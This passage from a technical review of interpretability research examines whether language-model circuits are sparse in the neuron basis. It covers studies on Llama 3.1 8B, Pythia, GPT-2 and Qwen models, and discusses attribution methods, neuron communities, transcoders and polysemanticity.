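A language model should prefer "have" to "has" after "The secretaries near the cars". Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the neurons behind this choice in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers of 14,336 gated neurons. For each of four sentence patterns, they used 300 pairs of singular and plural sentences to find the neurons and 40 more pairs to test them. They count each neuron at each token position as a separate node, so a five-token sentence has about 2.3 million candidate nodes.

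Their measure of the behaviour, m, is the gap between the model's raw scores (logits) for the right and the wrong verb form. They run the model with some of the candidate nodes held at their averages and calculate two scores:

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

completeness = (m_rest − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

Here m_full is the gap in the intact model, m_circuit the gap when only the circuit keeps its true activations, m_rest the gap when only the candidates outside the circuit do, and m_none the gap when no candidate does. If these four gaps are 4, 3.65, 0.85 and 0.5, faithfulness is 3.15/3.5 = 0.9 and completeness is 0.35/3.5 = 0.1. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Faithfulness measures whether the circuit is sufficient, and completeness measures whether it is necessary as a group. Backup neurons outside the circuit would keep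 m_rest high and so raise completeness above 0.

Both scores concern only the choice between two verb forms. A neuron that raises "has" and "have" equally does not change m, so the circuit can leave out neurons that the model needs to predict a verb at all.

### Neurons and output coordinates

Earlier comparisons often made neurons look like poor units for circuits because they used the coordinates of the feedforward block's output as nodes, rather than the neurons' activations. The output matrix (the down-projection) produces these coordinates by adding up the neurons' output vectors, each scaled by its neuron's activation. In Llama 3.1 8B, it turns 14,336 activations into 4,096 coordinates. Arora and colleagues found that circuits made of activations were about 100 times smaller than equally faithful circuits made of output coordinates, and the factor was similar in Google's Gemma 2 2B.

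They suggest that this is because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which favors aligning meaningful quantities with single neurons during training. The coordinates of the residual stream have no comparable role, since a rotation can change them without affecting the model. A single neuron's output vector typically has nonzero entries in nearly all 4,096 coordinates, so a circuit of coordinates may need thousands of nodes to preserve one neuron's contribution.

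### Choosing the neurons with RelP

Ablating millions of candidates one at a time would take too long, so researchers estimate their importance from gradients. A single backward pass gives the rate at which m changes with each activation, and a neuron's score is its activation times this rate. However, ordinary gradients can be very noisy in deep networks.

RelP, short for relevance patching, reduces the noise by taking the gradient in a simplified copy of the model. The copy freezes each normalisation's divisor, the attention weights and the sigmoid factor in Swish at their values on the current input, so its output on that input is unchanged. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) compared the resulting scores with the measured effects of replacing activations. The task was to complete sentences in which one named person gives something to another. For the feedforward outputs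 of GPT-2 large, RelP's scores correlated at 0.956 with the measured effects, compared with 0.006 for scores from ordinary gradients.

Gated neurons need one more adjustment, the half rule. With the sigmoid factor frozen at s, a gated neuron computes s × g × u, where g is the gate's pre-activation and u is the linear reading. For example, if the input is a single number x = 1, with g = 2x, u = 3x and s = 0.88, the activation is 5.28. The input times the gradient is 10.56, twice the activation, because the product is quadratic in x. Halving the gradient corrects this. Without the half rule, each gated neuron would double the value of a path through it, so a path through five would be counted at 32 times its correct value.

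The half rule also divides a gated neuron's activation among its sources, which splitting the two branches separately cannot do. If a source contributes g_s to the gate and u_s to the linear reading, its share is s(g_s × u + g × u_s)/2, and the shares add up to the activation when there are no bias terms. These shares do not predict the effect of ablating a source. If one source supplies the whole gate and another the whole linear reading, each is assigned half the activation, but removing either would reduce the activation to zero.

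With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness on subject-verb agreement. The circuits were about as small as those built from learned features. RelP also beat integrated gradients, an older method that averages gradients over several steps and here took ten backward passes instead of one. Arora and colleagues measured faithfulness and completeness on the original model, so errors in the simplified copy could lead to a poor choice of neurons but could not inflate the scores. They ablated only feedforward neurons and left the attention blocks running.

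### Testing the connections between neurons

The 200 neurons show how many nodes the behaviour needs but not how they depend on one another. Arora and colleagues also tested connections, which makes theirs the circuit study closest to the dependency hypothesis. They took the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and scored each possible connection from a source s to a later target t:

flow = (contribution of s to t / activation of t) × RelP score of t

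The first factor is the share of the target's activation that comes from the source. The second is the target's importance to the verb choice.

The contribution of s to t can be a direct effect or a total effect. Suppose neuron A adds 1 to neuron T directly and also raises neuron B by 2, and each unit of B adds 3 to T. A's direct effect on T is 1, and its total effect is 1 + 2 × 3 = 7. Total effects count the contribution through B twice, once for A and once for B, and can suggest a direct connection where none exists. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026), which scores pairs of attention heads by total effect, cautions that a high score does not show that the two heads communicate directly.

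Arora and colleagues isolated direct effects by stopping the gradient at every feedforward block between the two neurons. The gradient could still pass through attention, so one of their direct edges can connect neurons at different token positions. Knittel and Pfister would count that influence under an attention dimension, so the two studies use "direct" slightly differently.

Direct effects worked better than total effects or integrated gradients. Keeping only the strongest edges, which the paper describes as about 100,000 edges or 10% of the candidates, gave a faithfulness of over 80%. These two figures do not quite agree, because a thousand neurons form at most 499,500 pairs in which one comes before the other. 100,000 edges would therefore be about 20% of the candidates, and 10% would be about 50,000 edges. Both figures would be right if the percentage referred to all one million ordered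 pairs, half of which are impossible because information cannot flow backwards. Each neuron keeps an average of 50 to 100 incoming edges out of roughly 500 candidates.

This result is less similar than it first appears to Knittel and Pfister's finding that 10% of a neuron's sources preserve much of its variation. The flow score ranks edges by their importance to agreement, and an edge can matter a great deal to its target without mattering to agreement. Suppose one source supplies 80% of the activation of a neuron whose RelP score is 0.01, and another supplies 5% of the activation of a neuron whose score is 1. The flows are 0.008 and 0.05, so the second edge ranks higher although its target depends on it far less.

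The intervention is also weaker than Knittel and Pfister's. The paper defines mean ablation as replacing the activations of whole neurons, so removing an edge affects the result only if it leaves a neuron with no incoming or no outgoing edges, which removes that neuron from the circuit. A neuron that keeps 50 of its 500 edges still receives input from the other 450 sources, as long as those neurons remain in the circuit. The 80% figure is therefore good evidence that the edge scores identify the right neurons, but not that those neurons could work with a tenth of their inputs. One could test this by holding the excluded contributions at their averages separately for each target, as Knittel and Pfister do, and measuring agreement again.

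When researchers rank neurons rather than edges, the choice between direct and total effects matters less near the top of the ranking. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) scored neurons both ways in Pythia-1B, another open language model. The two rankings shared 42 of their top 50 neurons but only 356 of their top 1,024.

### From Dallas to Austin

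Arora and colleagues also traced a circuit in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B for the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The question doesn't name Texas, so the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. The researchers kept each neuron that accounted for at least 0.5% of the combined scores of the five most likely next tokens, which left 257 neurons. They had excluded 12 others by hand because these appeared in every circuit and at many token positions.

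They picked 23 neurons with especially meaningful automatic descriptions from the 257 and sorted them into six clusters, for Dallas, Texas, states, capitals, producing the name of a capital, and producing "Austin". They then multiplied the activations of one cluster at a time by a factor between −4 and 4. For five clusters, this changed the model's top prediction in a way that fitted the cluster's supposed role. Suppressing the Texas neurons, for example, made the model name the capital of a different state. Changing the "state" cluster did not alter the top prediction.

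The steering results show that small groups of neurons can control separate steps of the answer. But these neurons make up less than a tenth of the circuit, and Arora and colleagues chose both the neurons and the strength of each change. A broader test changed the activation of a single neuron in layer 23, from the cluster for producing a capital. This made the model answer with the state instead of the capital on most of the 50 questions in the dataset.

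### Twenty-eight neurons for addition

An even smaller group of neurons performs much of the addition in Llama 3.1 8B. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) studied the model on plain sums and on questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model turns the months question into ordinary addition, 6 + 8 = 14, and later converts 14 into February. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the model's internal state from a plain sum into a question about months, the model often answered with the month that matched the sum.

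To find the neurons responsible for addition, researchers located the directions in the residual stream that carry the result, then selected the 28 neurons in layer 18 (0.2% of the layer) whose output vectors lay largely within the space spanned by those directions. Setting these neurons to zero cut accuracy on sums from 95% to 24%, while setting the rest of the layer's neurons to zero instead left it at 86%. Most of the errors in the second test were on sums of two large numbers, which suggests that the selection had missed some neurons.

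The 28 neurons form groups that represent the sum in cycles of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. For 18 + 4, the group with a cycle of 10 represents a remainder of 2, and the group with a cycle of 2 represents an even number. Within each group, the neurons' scaled output vectors add up to a direction that represents the correct remainder, and no single neuron computes the sum.

This mechanism also includes gated neurons with two different sets of dependencies. On questions about hours, days and months, the gates of about 17 of the 28 neurons respond to one of the two numbers being added, and the linear readings respond to the other. One neuron's gate is active when the starting hour is a multiple of five, while its linear reading responds when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 after division by five. Knittel and Pfister's single-neuron test of Qwen lists sources only for the gate,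 and such a list could leave out half of what a neuron like this computes. On plain sums, the gate and linear reading of all 28 neurons each respond to both numbers.

### Finding groups without choosing a behaviour first

Researchers chose to study agreement, capitals and addition because they expected these behaviours to have a clear mechanism. Finding out how common small groups of neurons are requires starting from ordinary text. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) did this in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, again using Llama 3.1 8B, with ten million prompts from web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text.

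For each prompt, they scored every neuron at the last token by the size of its activation times the gradient of the log probability of the model's top prediction, and kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer. They linked two neurons if both appeared together in these lists much more often than expected from their separate frequencies. A standard algorithm for finding densely connected clusters then divided this graph into groups, which they call communities. They ran it at six settings, from coarse to fine, and kept communities of up to 128 neurons. They left out the last two layers, where importance seemed to be spread over more neurons even for a single prompt.

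The communities were tested on another ten million prompts. Each test sets activations to zero at the last token in some or all of the layers a community spans, and measures the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original and altered predictions. If the original model is certain of the next token, a divergence of 0.7 means that token's probability has fallen to about 50%, and a divergence of 0.2 means it has fallen to 82%. A community explains a prompt if it passes all three tests.

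| Test | Neurons set to zero in the chosen layers | Required divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Community necessity | The community | At least 0.7 |
| Layer necessity | All except "always on" neurons | At least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | All except the community and "always on" neurons | At most 0.2 |

The layer test guards against a trivial pass. If the chosen layers had no effect on the prediction, any community would seem sufficient.

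The 17 "always on" neurons are those that rank among the most important in their layer on more than a fifth of prompts. Some are also among the 12 neurons that Arora and colleagues excluded by hand. They may need special treatment here because zero ablation, unlike mean ablation, also removes a neuron's steady contribution.

### Six neurons for the word after "an"

One community of neurons raises the probability of vowel-initial words after the article "an". Shilov and colleagues tested six of its neurons, each in a different layer, on 8,000 prompts ending in "an". Setting the six to zero gave a median divergence of 4.99, while removing six randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect. When they set all 86,016 neurons in those layers to zero except the six and four always-on neurons, the median divergence was only 0.053.

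Removing every neuron in the six layers except the four always-on ones gave a divergence of 3.15, less than the 4.99 from removing only the six neurons, so the other neurons in those layers seem to push the prediction in a different direction when the community is missing. The result concerns only these six layers at the last token. The other 26 feedforward blocks and all the attention blocks were still running, so the six neurons are not a complete circuit for the behaviour.

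### How much of the model's behaviour such groups explain

Communities explained at least one layer's contribution on 10.3% of the held-out prompts. The share fell to 8.7% when a single community had to explain at least four layers, and to 3.3% when it had to explain at least twelve. Communities of no more than 16 neurons explained at least one layer's contribution on 6.7% of the prompts.

Because there are thousands of communities and many possible sets of layers, some prompts will pass by chance. To estimate how many, Shilov and colleagues swapped neurons at random between communities within each layer. In a separate run with one million discovery prompts, the shuffled communities explained 2.91% of prompts and the real ones 9.94%. This control is demanding because the shuffled communities contain the same important neurons in the wrong combinations. The difference indicates that most of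 the coverage depends on which neurons are grouped together, though the comparison covers only the one-layer standard.

The method leaves about nine prompts in ten unexplained. Shilov and colleagues note that it may have missed many groups because it analyses only the last token and assigns each neuron to one community at a time. It also finds frequent behaviours more easily. When a language model sorted the communities by function, 42% of them completed common phrases and another 20% mostly made particular words less likely. Grammar accounted for only 3% of the communities but 15% of the prompts that the sorted communities explained.

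### Redundancy within a group

The "an" community also shows that a set of neurons can be necessary even when no single neuron in it is. Shilov and colleagues tested all 64 combinations of the six neurons on 100 prompts, with the other neurons in those layers still set to zero. Each of the six is in a different layer, so the table names them by layer.

| Neurons kept | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
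| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| Layers 14 and 5 | 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| All except layers 14 and 5 | 0.65 |
| Layer 14 | 0.68 |
| All except layers 14, 5 and 12 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 is the strongest on its own, but removing it from the full group changes almost nothing, and the pair from layers 5 and 12 can largely replace it. Someone who ablated one neuron at a time would conclude that none of the six matters, and a search for the smallest sufficient set would find two and could miss the other four. Shilov and colleagues call this arrangement "redundant voting". Other groups have little redundancy. In one that copies a name from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron in layer 23 raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

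A later neuron that receives the signal of such a redundant group has several partly interchangeable sources for it. The relevance score tends to underestimate these sources because their contributions vary together.

### One neuron in many circuits

A neuron can have a long list of dependencies even if each circuit it belongs to is small, because it can take part in many behaviours. Arora and colleagues found a neuron in layer 28 that contributes to the answer almost only when a sum ends in 7. Its automatically generated description, based on ordinary text, is about years such as 2017 and 1797 in passages about US presidents or historical timelines. The neuron needs information about the two numbers when it contributes to a sum, but in a history passage it presumably depends on neurons that respond to dates and context, and these may be quite different from the ones it uses for sums.

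If a neuron took part in 50 behaviours and used a different set of 100 sources for each, its list of sources for all text would have 5,000 entries. That is about 12% of the sources of a last-layer neuron in GPT-2 small, which is more than the 10% that Knittel and Pfister kept in the lists they tested. A single circuit would not show this, because it would contain only 100 of those sources. If the same few sources served most of the behaviours, the list could stay short. The 28 addition neurons, which serve sums, hours, weekdays and months, show that some reuse occurs.

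A circuit can be large even when each neuron in it has few sources. If every neuron had just ten sources, tracing a prediction back three steps from one neuron could lead to 1,000 others. Researchers therefore have to measure the size of a circuit separately from the number of sources per neuron.

### Circuits that shrink during training

A model can keep the same behaviour while the number of neurons that produce it changes. Yao and colleagues tracked subject-verb agreement through the training of Pythia-1B and ten versions of Pythia-410M that started from different random seeds. By step 2,000 of 143,000, Pythia-1B chose the right verb for both members of 99% of its test pairs, and the median for the smaller models was 97%. By the end of training, these figures had fallen slightly to 95% and 92%.

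At each stage, they ranked neurons at the subject's position with RelP and estimated how many of the top ones were needed for at least 50% necessity and 50% sufficiency. They measured necessity by mean ablation. To measure sufficiency, they gave the chosen neurons their activations from the matching sentence with the opposite number, such as "keys" instead of "key", and measured how far the verb preference moved towards that sentence's. This differs from testing sufficiency by keeping a set of neurons and ablating the rest.

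| Model | Step 2,000 | 5,000 | 8,000 | 18,000 | 50,000 | 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 555 | 83 | 42 | 21 | 41 | 31 |
| Pythia-410M, seed 1 | 462 | 170 | 85 | 22 | 12 | 6 |
| Pythia-410M, seed 2 | 345 | 153 | 39 | 29 | 23 | 48 |
| Pythia-410M, seed 9 | 472 | 154 | 47 | 24 | 36 | 58 |
| Pythia-410M, seed 3 | 491 | 68 | 35 | 14 | 12 | 30 |
| Pythia-410M, seed 4 | 446 | 357 | 349 | 160 | 35 | 255 |

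All the circuits ended smaller than they were at step 2,000, but the decline was not always steady. The circuit in Pythia-1B doubled in size between steps 18,000 and 50,000 before shrinking again. The circuits for seeds 2 and 9 more than doubled after their low points, mostly by adding neurons to the existing ones. Training loss rose suddenly for seeds 3 and 4, and almost none of the earlier neurons remained in their circuits afterward. Small changes in size may be partly noise, since Yao and colleagues tested only sizes that were powers of two and interpolated between them.

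The connections changed as well. In Pythia-1B, two attention heads in the last layer at first carried the subject's grammatical number to the position where the model predicts the verb. By step 18,000, a head two layers earlier had become the most important, and many of the relevant neurons had shifted from the old route to the new one. So a neuron's dependencies can change while the model's behaviour stays nearly the same.

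Yao and colleagues built a circuit for the fully trained Pythia-1B, partly by hand, from 18 neurons and this attention head. Ablating the circuit reduced the model's preference for the right verb by 78%, from 3.48 to 0.76 in log probability. Replacing its activations with those from the opposite sentence moved the preference to −2.29, which is 83% of the way to that sentence's value of −3.48. On sentences from Wikipedia, the two figures were 73% and 82%. The circuit covers one main route, and the researchers do not present it as the complete mechanism.

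Nearly all of the head's effect passed through a single direction in its 256-dimensional output. Because the choice of attention dimensions is arbitrary, a neuron that reads this direction could have dozens of the head's dimensions counted as separate sources, even though they all carry one signal. Rotating the head's coordinates to line up with the direction would reduce those sources to one.

Knittel and Pfister tested only finished models, so it is unknown whether dependency lists also get shorter during training. Pythia's saved checkpoints would allow a direct test, since the masking method needs only a model's weights and sample text. If the lists stayed the same length while the agreement circuit shrank from 555 neurons to 31, the two kinds of sparsity would have separate causes.

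## Whether neurons are the right units for counting dependencies

A dependency list consists of neurons and attention dimensions. Its length depends on that choice of units, because the same computation can look sparse in one set of units and dense in another.

### Rotating the coordinates

Suppose an attention head outputs two numbers, (s, 0), on every token, where s is a signal such as whether the subject is plural. The columns of the output matrix are u₁ and u₂, so the head adds s × u₁ to the residual stream. A later neuron has an alignment of 1 with u₁ and 0 with u₂, so it depends on one attention dimension.

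Suppose we rotate the head's value vectors so that (s, 0) becomes (0.6s, 0.8s), and undo the rotation by changing the columns of the output matrix to 0.6u₁ − 0.8u₂ and 0.8u₁ + 0.6u₂. The head still adds s × u₁, because the u₂ parts cancel, and the model behaves as before. But the neuron now receives 0.36s from one dimension and 0.64s from the other, so it has two sources instead of one.

Heads in GPT-2 small have 64 dimensions. If a rotation spreads s evenly over all of them, each dimension contributes s/64, and its relevance score is 1/4,096 of the original score. The 64 scores add up to only 1/64 of the original, because the relevance score does not account for how the contributions vary together. A list could then leave out the head, even though the neuron depends on it as much as before.

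Scoring whole heads would avoid the problem. If a is the list of a neuron's 64 alignments with a head's dimensions, and C is the covariance matrix of those dimensions after division by Z, the variance of the head's total contribution is

R_head = aᵀCa

A rotation changes a and C but not R_head. Counting attention sources by head would give a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 small 144 sources instead of 9,216.

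Even a whole head may be too small a unit. According to *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025), several first-layer heads in GPT-2 small jointly produce an approximately linear summary of the surrounding text, which feedforward neurons use as input. One first-layer neuron uses this summary to distinguish Commonwealth English from American English. Such a neuron's dependency list could include dimensions from all of these heads, even though the neuron uses a single property of the text.

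Neurons do not have this problem, because the nonlinearity acts on each of them separately. For example, two ReLU neurons with pre-activations (1, −1) have activations (1, 0). Rotating the pre-activations by 45 degrees gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Rotating back then gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0), so the rotation changes what the block computes. Gated neurons cannot be rotated freely either, because each gate multiplies only its own neuron's linear reading.

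The number of neurons on a list is therefore not arbitrary in the way that the number of attention dimensions is. But a model can still spread a meaningful quantity over many neurons, and a later neuron that depends on this quantity would then have many sources.

### Neurons that respond to unrelated inputs

The main reason to doubt that neurons are natural units is that many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to seemingly unrelated inputs. Cammarata recounts the most famous example, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Early results for language models looked worse. When Bricken and colleagues rated neurons in a one-layer model in 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. In the same year, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable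 by its most generous measure.

Superposition became the leading explanation for polysemantic neurons, but *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that it is only one possible cause. Suppose a model has two gated neurons and two features. The first feature sets the neurons' activations to (1, 1), and the second sets them to (1, −1). Each neuron responds to both features, but this is not superposition, because the two directions are at right angles and there are no more features than neurons.

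Either arrangement makes dependencies between neurons denser than dependencies between features. A later neuron that depends only on the first feature has to add the outputs of both neurons to cancel the second feature. The features could therefore have a sparse dependency graph, but neurons would be the wrong units for finding it.

### Learned features as units

A common response is to train a second model to find better units. A sparse autoencoder computes a large number of features from a vector x in the original model and then tries to rebuild x from them:

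f_i = max(0, e_i · x + c_i)

x̂ = b + Σ f_i d_i

Training adjusts the reading directions e_i, the writing directions d_i and the constants so that x̂ is close to x while only a few features are active on each token. A transcoder has the same form, but usually takes the input of a feedforward block and predicts its output. This replaces the block's computation with one that researchers hope is easier to understand.

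nuppal (2026), in *Tracing Feature Circuits*, describes a set of transcoders that replaces every attention and feedforward block in GPT-2. For the part of attention that decides where each head looks, two transcoders learn features of the current token and of the tokens it might attend to, with about 10 to 20 features active per token. Training rewards them for reproducing the heads' attention patterns. These patterns are the same in any rotated version of the head, so the features do not inherit an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

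Each feature reads from one direction and writes to another, so one feature's contribution to another has the same form as one neuron's contribution to another. We can therefore ask whether each feature depends on only a few earlier ones.

Ordinary training rewards having few active features but not having few connections between them, and each feature typically remains slightly sensitive to many others. Together, these weak connections can have a large effect.

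### Transcoders with few connections

One way to get sparse dependencies between features is to train for them. A cross-layer transcoder is a transcoder whose features read the stream at one layer but can write to the feedforward outputs of that layer and all later ones. The sparsely connected version adds an on-off switch for every pair of features. In simplified form, the pre-activation of feature t is

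z_t = Σ m_ts (e_t · d_s) f_s + c_t

where m_ts is 1 if feature t may read feature s and 0 otherwise. The switches are the same for every token. This is the condition that Knittel and Pfister test in neurons, but here training can change the units to suit it.

Training computes the features twice on each text, once from the original model's true activations and once from only the masked sums of earlier features. The training objective penalises reconstruction errors in both runs, differences between the two runs, and switches that are on. Much as in Knittel and Pfister's method, every feature still receives the initial embeddings, and the attention patterns and normalisation divisors come from the original model.

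An early experiment applied this method to Pythia-70M, a model with six layers. Shorter lists of connections made the copy of the model less accurate. The reconstruction error stayed high even with every switch on, because the features in each layer receive the errors of earlier layers. In the version with a median of about 100 connections per feature, many of the features and connections made sense. One feature responded to capitalised words after "of" and another to function definitions, but some followed no clear pattern. Many features were never active, a problem that also arose without sparse connections.

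In Pythia, the attention and feedforward blocks of a layer run in parallel, so a neuron receives input only from earlier layers. A neuron in the last layer of Pythia-70M therefore has 12,800 sources, and a list of 10% of them would have 1,280 entries. A hundred connections is far fewer, but they belong to a substitute that reproduces the original activations poorly, while Knittel and Pfister's lists use the original model's own neurons and weights. Nobody has yet tested both methods on the same model at equal accuracy, so it is unclear which units need fewer connections.

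### The costs of learned features

Reconstruction error is a problem for ordinary sparse autoencoders too. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders then available into a single layer made a language model predict text about as badly as a model trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the compute. The estimate relies on extrapolating the usual relationship between compute and loss, and it is two years old. Bushnaq adds that the damage is easy to overlook because many papers report a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 as equal to a rise from 4.5 to 5.0. The first rise is much worse, since the last improvements in a good model take the most compute.

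The reconstruction error also affects the counting of dependencies. For any one token, a neuron's pre-activation can be split exactly among neurons, attention dimensions and embeddings, but a split among learned features needs an extra term for the error. This term is an unexplained source that may influence every target. Omitting it makes the list of dependencies look complete when it is not.

Another difficulty is feature splitting, in which training finds many specific features where a later component uses a single general feature. If a target responds to animals, it may need connections to separate features for elephants, lizards, cats and hundreds of other species. Its list of dependencies is then long even though it depends on a single direction. Adding an "animal" feature does not solve the problem, because on a token about elephants, the "animal" and "elephant" features would both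 write the part they share, and the reconstruction would count it twice. Researchers sometimes group split features by hand, which shortens the list but makes its length depend on their judgement.

Training learned features also takes a lot of computation, and making their connections sparse takes more. With 10,000 features in each of 12 layers, there are 6.6 billion pairs of features in different layers, each with its own switch. Using neurons requires no such training. The circuits for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B were about as small with neurons as with learned features, so the extra computation does not always produce a sparser description.

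Finally, learned features may explain the model without explaining why a particular neuron is active, which is the question behind the dependency hypothesis. Someone who understood every feature in a block would know what the block contributes, but any one neuron might still be a long sum of unrelated features.

### The case for neurons

The argument for returning to neurons contains two claims that are easy to confuse. One is about legibility (whether a short description fits what a neuron responds to or writes), and the other is about dependence (whether few sources determine its activation). A neuron that responds only to the word "Paris" is legible even if it adds up weak signals from 5,000 sources. It is also possible for a neuron to depend on just three sources without anyone being able to say what they have in common.

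Cammarata's October 2026 essay is mainly about legibility. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a gated neuron has a positive and a negative pole. About 7% have two related jobs, and about 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He acknowledges that these figures depend on how many weak activations the audit includes and on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also activates weakly on other voyages and on steam engines. inneratom-ai's reply counts how many neurons each of 23 models needs, but does not test whether most poles have one main job.

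He argues that most apparent polysemanticity comes from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's role broadens during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then also "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The three inputs are related, so the neuron remains fairly easy to interpret. But detecting the full phrase requires different evidence from detecting the letters, so each extension may add new sources, and a neuron with a single coherent role can have many dependencies.

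In 2019, Cammarata and his colleague Chris Olah found a circuit in the image model InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They thought the model was using superposition, storing the car feature in a combination of neurons for later neurons to read. In the essay, Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. If he is right, the best-known example of a feature hidden across unrelated neurons does not create the long dependency lists we would expect from superposition. However, this is only one circuit in an image model.

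He also retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of easily interpretable neurons in its last layer rose from almost none to at least 99%. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable, though neurons in the smaller ones represented coarser concepts, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car. This is evidence that a shortage of neurons need not force unrelated concepts to share a neuron, although the essay is informal and calls its conclusion a working hypothesis.

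Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, reaches a similar view on theoretical grounds. She expects a well-trained model that is close to its full capacity to have superposition in the residual stream but not in its neurons, because the stream needs compression much more and superposition in both places would create too much interference. Correcting the resulting errors would probably not be worthwhile. She adds that one method of splitting a model's weights into separate parts yielded fewer active parts in feedforward blocks than there were neurons.

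If Linsefors is right, a later neuron does not have to gather one feature from many unrelated neurons, which removes one reason to expect long lists of dependencies. The other reason is that output vectors overlap in the stream, so each neuron still receives a small contribution from nearly every source. Whether these contributions matter depends on how well training has arranged the directions, and can only be determined by measuring dependence.

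### What neurons write

Shone and Dunlap studied what each neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. What activates a neuron can differ from what it adds. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes "John" in two unrelated contexts, but an automatic description of what activates it does not mention John.

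They read the output vectors with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which turns a vector from the middle of a model into the concepts it represents. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a computation changes when each input changes slightly. The lens averages Jacobians over many token positions to get one linear map for each layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions give very noisy results that corrupt this average, and that a version that groups activations and mostly discards poor groups works better. A better lens could therefore change the 1% figure, since noise might hide one of a neuron's concepts or produce a false one.

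They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of them. This makes dependency lists easier to read, because a source that appears on the lists of neurons in ten different layers usually needs only one label instead of as many as ten. This finding doesn't show how long the lists are, because a vector can mean the same thing in every layer and still influence thousands of neurons.

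In a companion article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether legible neurons are useful. They selected neurons by what activates each one and what it writes, without training a new model or labelling examples. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' output vectors steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. These results support the legibility of neurons, since none of them required knowing a neuron's sources.

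### Neurons with several modes

A neuron that does the same thing in several contexts may have different causes in each. Tigges and colleagues investigated this in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B by tracing which earlier neurons drove a neuron's activation in a given context and how its output affected later neurons. They called the result a subcircuit and clustered each neuron's subcircuits into groups, or modes. A mode is therefore defined by a neuron's connections to other components, with the similarity of the texts secondary.

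Most neurons had either one mode or one mode with overwhelmingly more causal influence than the rest. The remaining neurons had a few modes. One neuron, for example, had a main mode related to Colorado and a rare mode for tornadoes.

Clustering can produce a few groups from almost any data, so a count of modes needs a baseline. Tigges and colleagues include random directions as baselines, the kind of explicit alternative that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends testing against. A random direction mixes many neurons, so if random directions had equally few modes, the result would reflect the clustering method or the text and give no reason to prefer neurons as units.

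They also tested short descriptions of the neurons. Given a description, a language model could tell a passage in which the neuron was active from random text with 95% accuracy. In another test, it simulated the neuron's strong activations token by token, and using the simulated values repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. These results concern how legible the neurons are, and only the study's work on modes addresses dependence.

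Knittel and Pfister give each neuron one list for all text, so the list has to cover every mode. Suppose a neuron has three modes with 400 sources each, 100 shared by all three modes and 300 unique to each. The fixed list needs 100 + 3 × 300 = 1,000 sources, but only 400 matter in any one context. The length of the list would therefore overstate how many sources the neuron depends on at a time, even before we exclude sources that are inactive on the current token.

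This cannot fully explain the long lists if most neurons have one mode or one dominant mode, because combining modes then adds little to their lists. Lists may also be long because a single mode has many sources. Some sources may be on a list only because the correlations that Knittel and Pfister report cover every token, while the modes describe only strong activations. These sources would help reproduce the weak variation on the remaining tokens, which has little effect on the model's later computation.

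The opposite error is also possible, because a list can score almost perfectly without covering a rare mode. Suppose 99% of a neuron's active tokens belong to its main mode and 1% to a rare one. If a list separates the main mode perfectly from inactive tokens but does no better than chance on the rare one, its AUROC is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.995.

Which modes appear depends on the text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) responds to the work on legible neurons by recalling that researchers took up mechanistic interpretability partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. Inventories of modes and dependency lists compiled from ordinary text might miss a mode that matters only in such a situation.

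Ranking each neuron's sources separately within each mode would show how much of a list's length comes from combining modes. Short lists with few shared entries would mean that the neuron depends on far fewer sources in any one mode than the fixed list suggests, while lists as long as the fixed one would mean that it depends on many sources in every mode. Ranking the sources using only tokens on which the target neuron is strongly active would show how many entries are needed only to explain its variation when it is weakly active.

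### Computation spread across neurons

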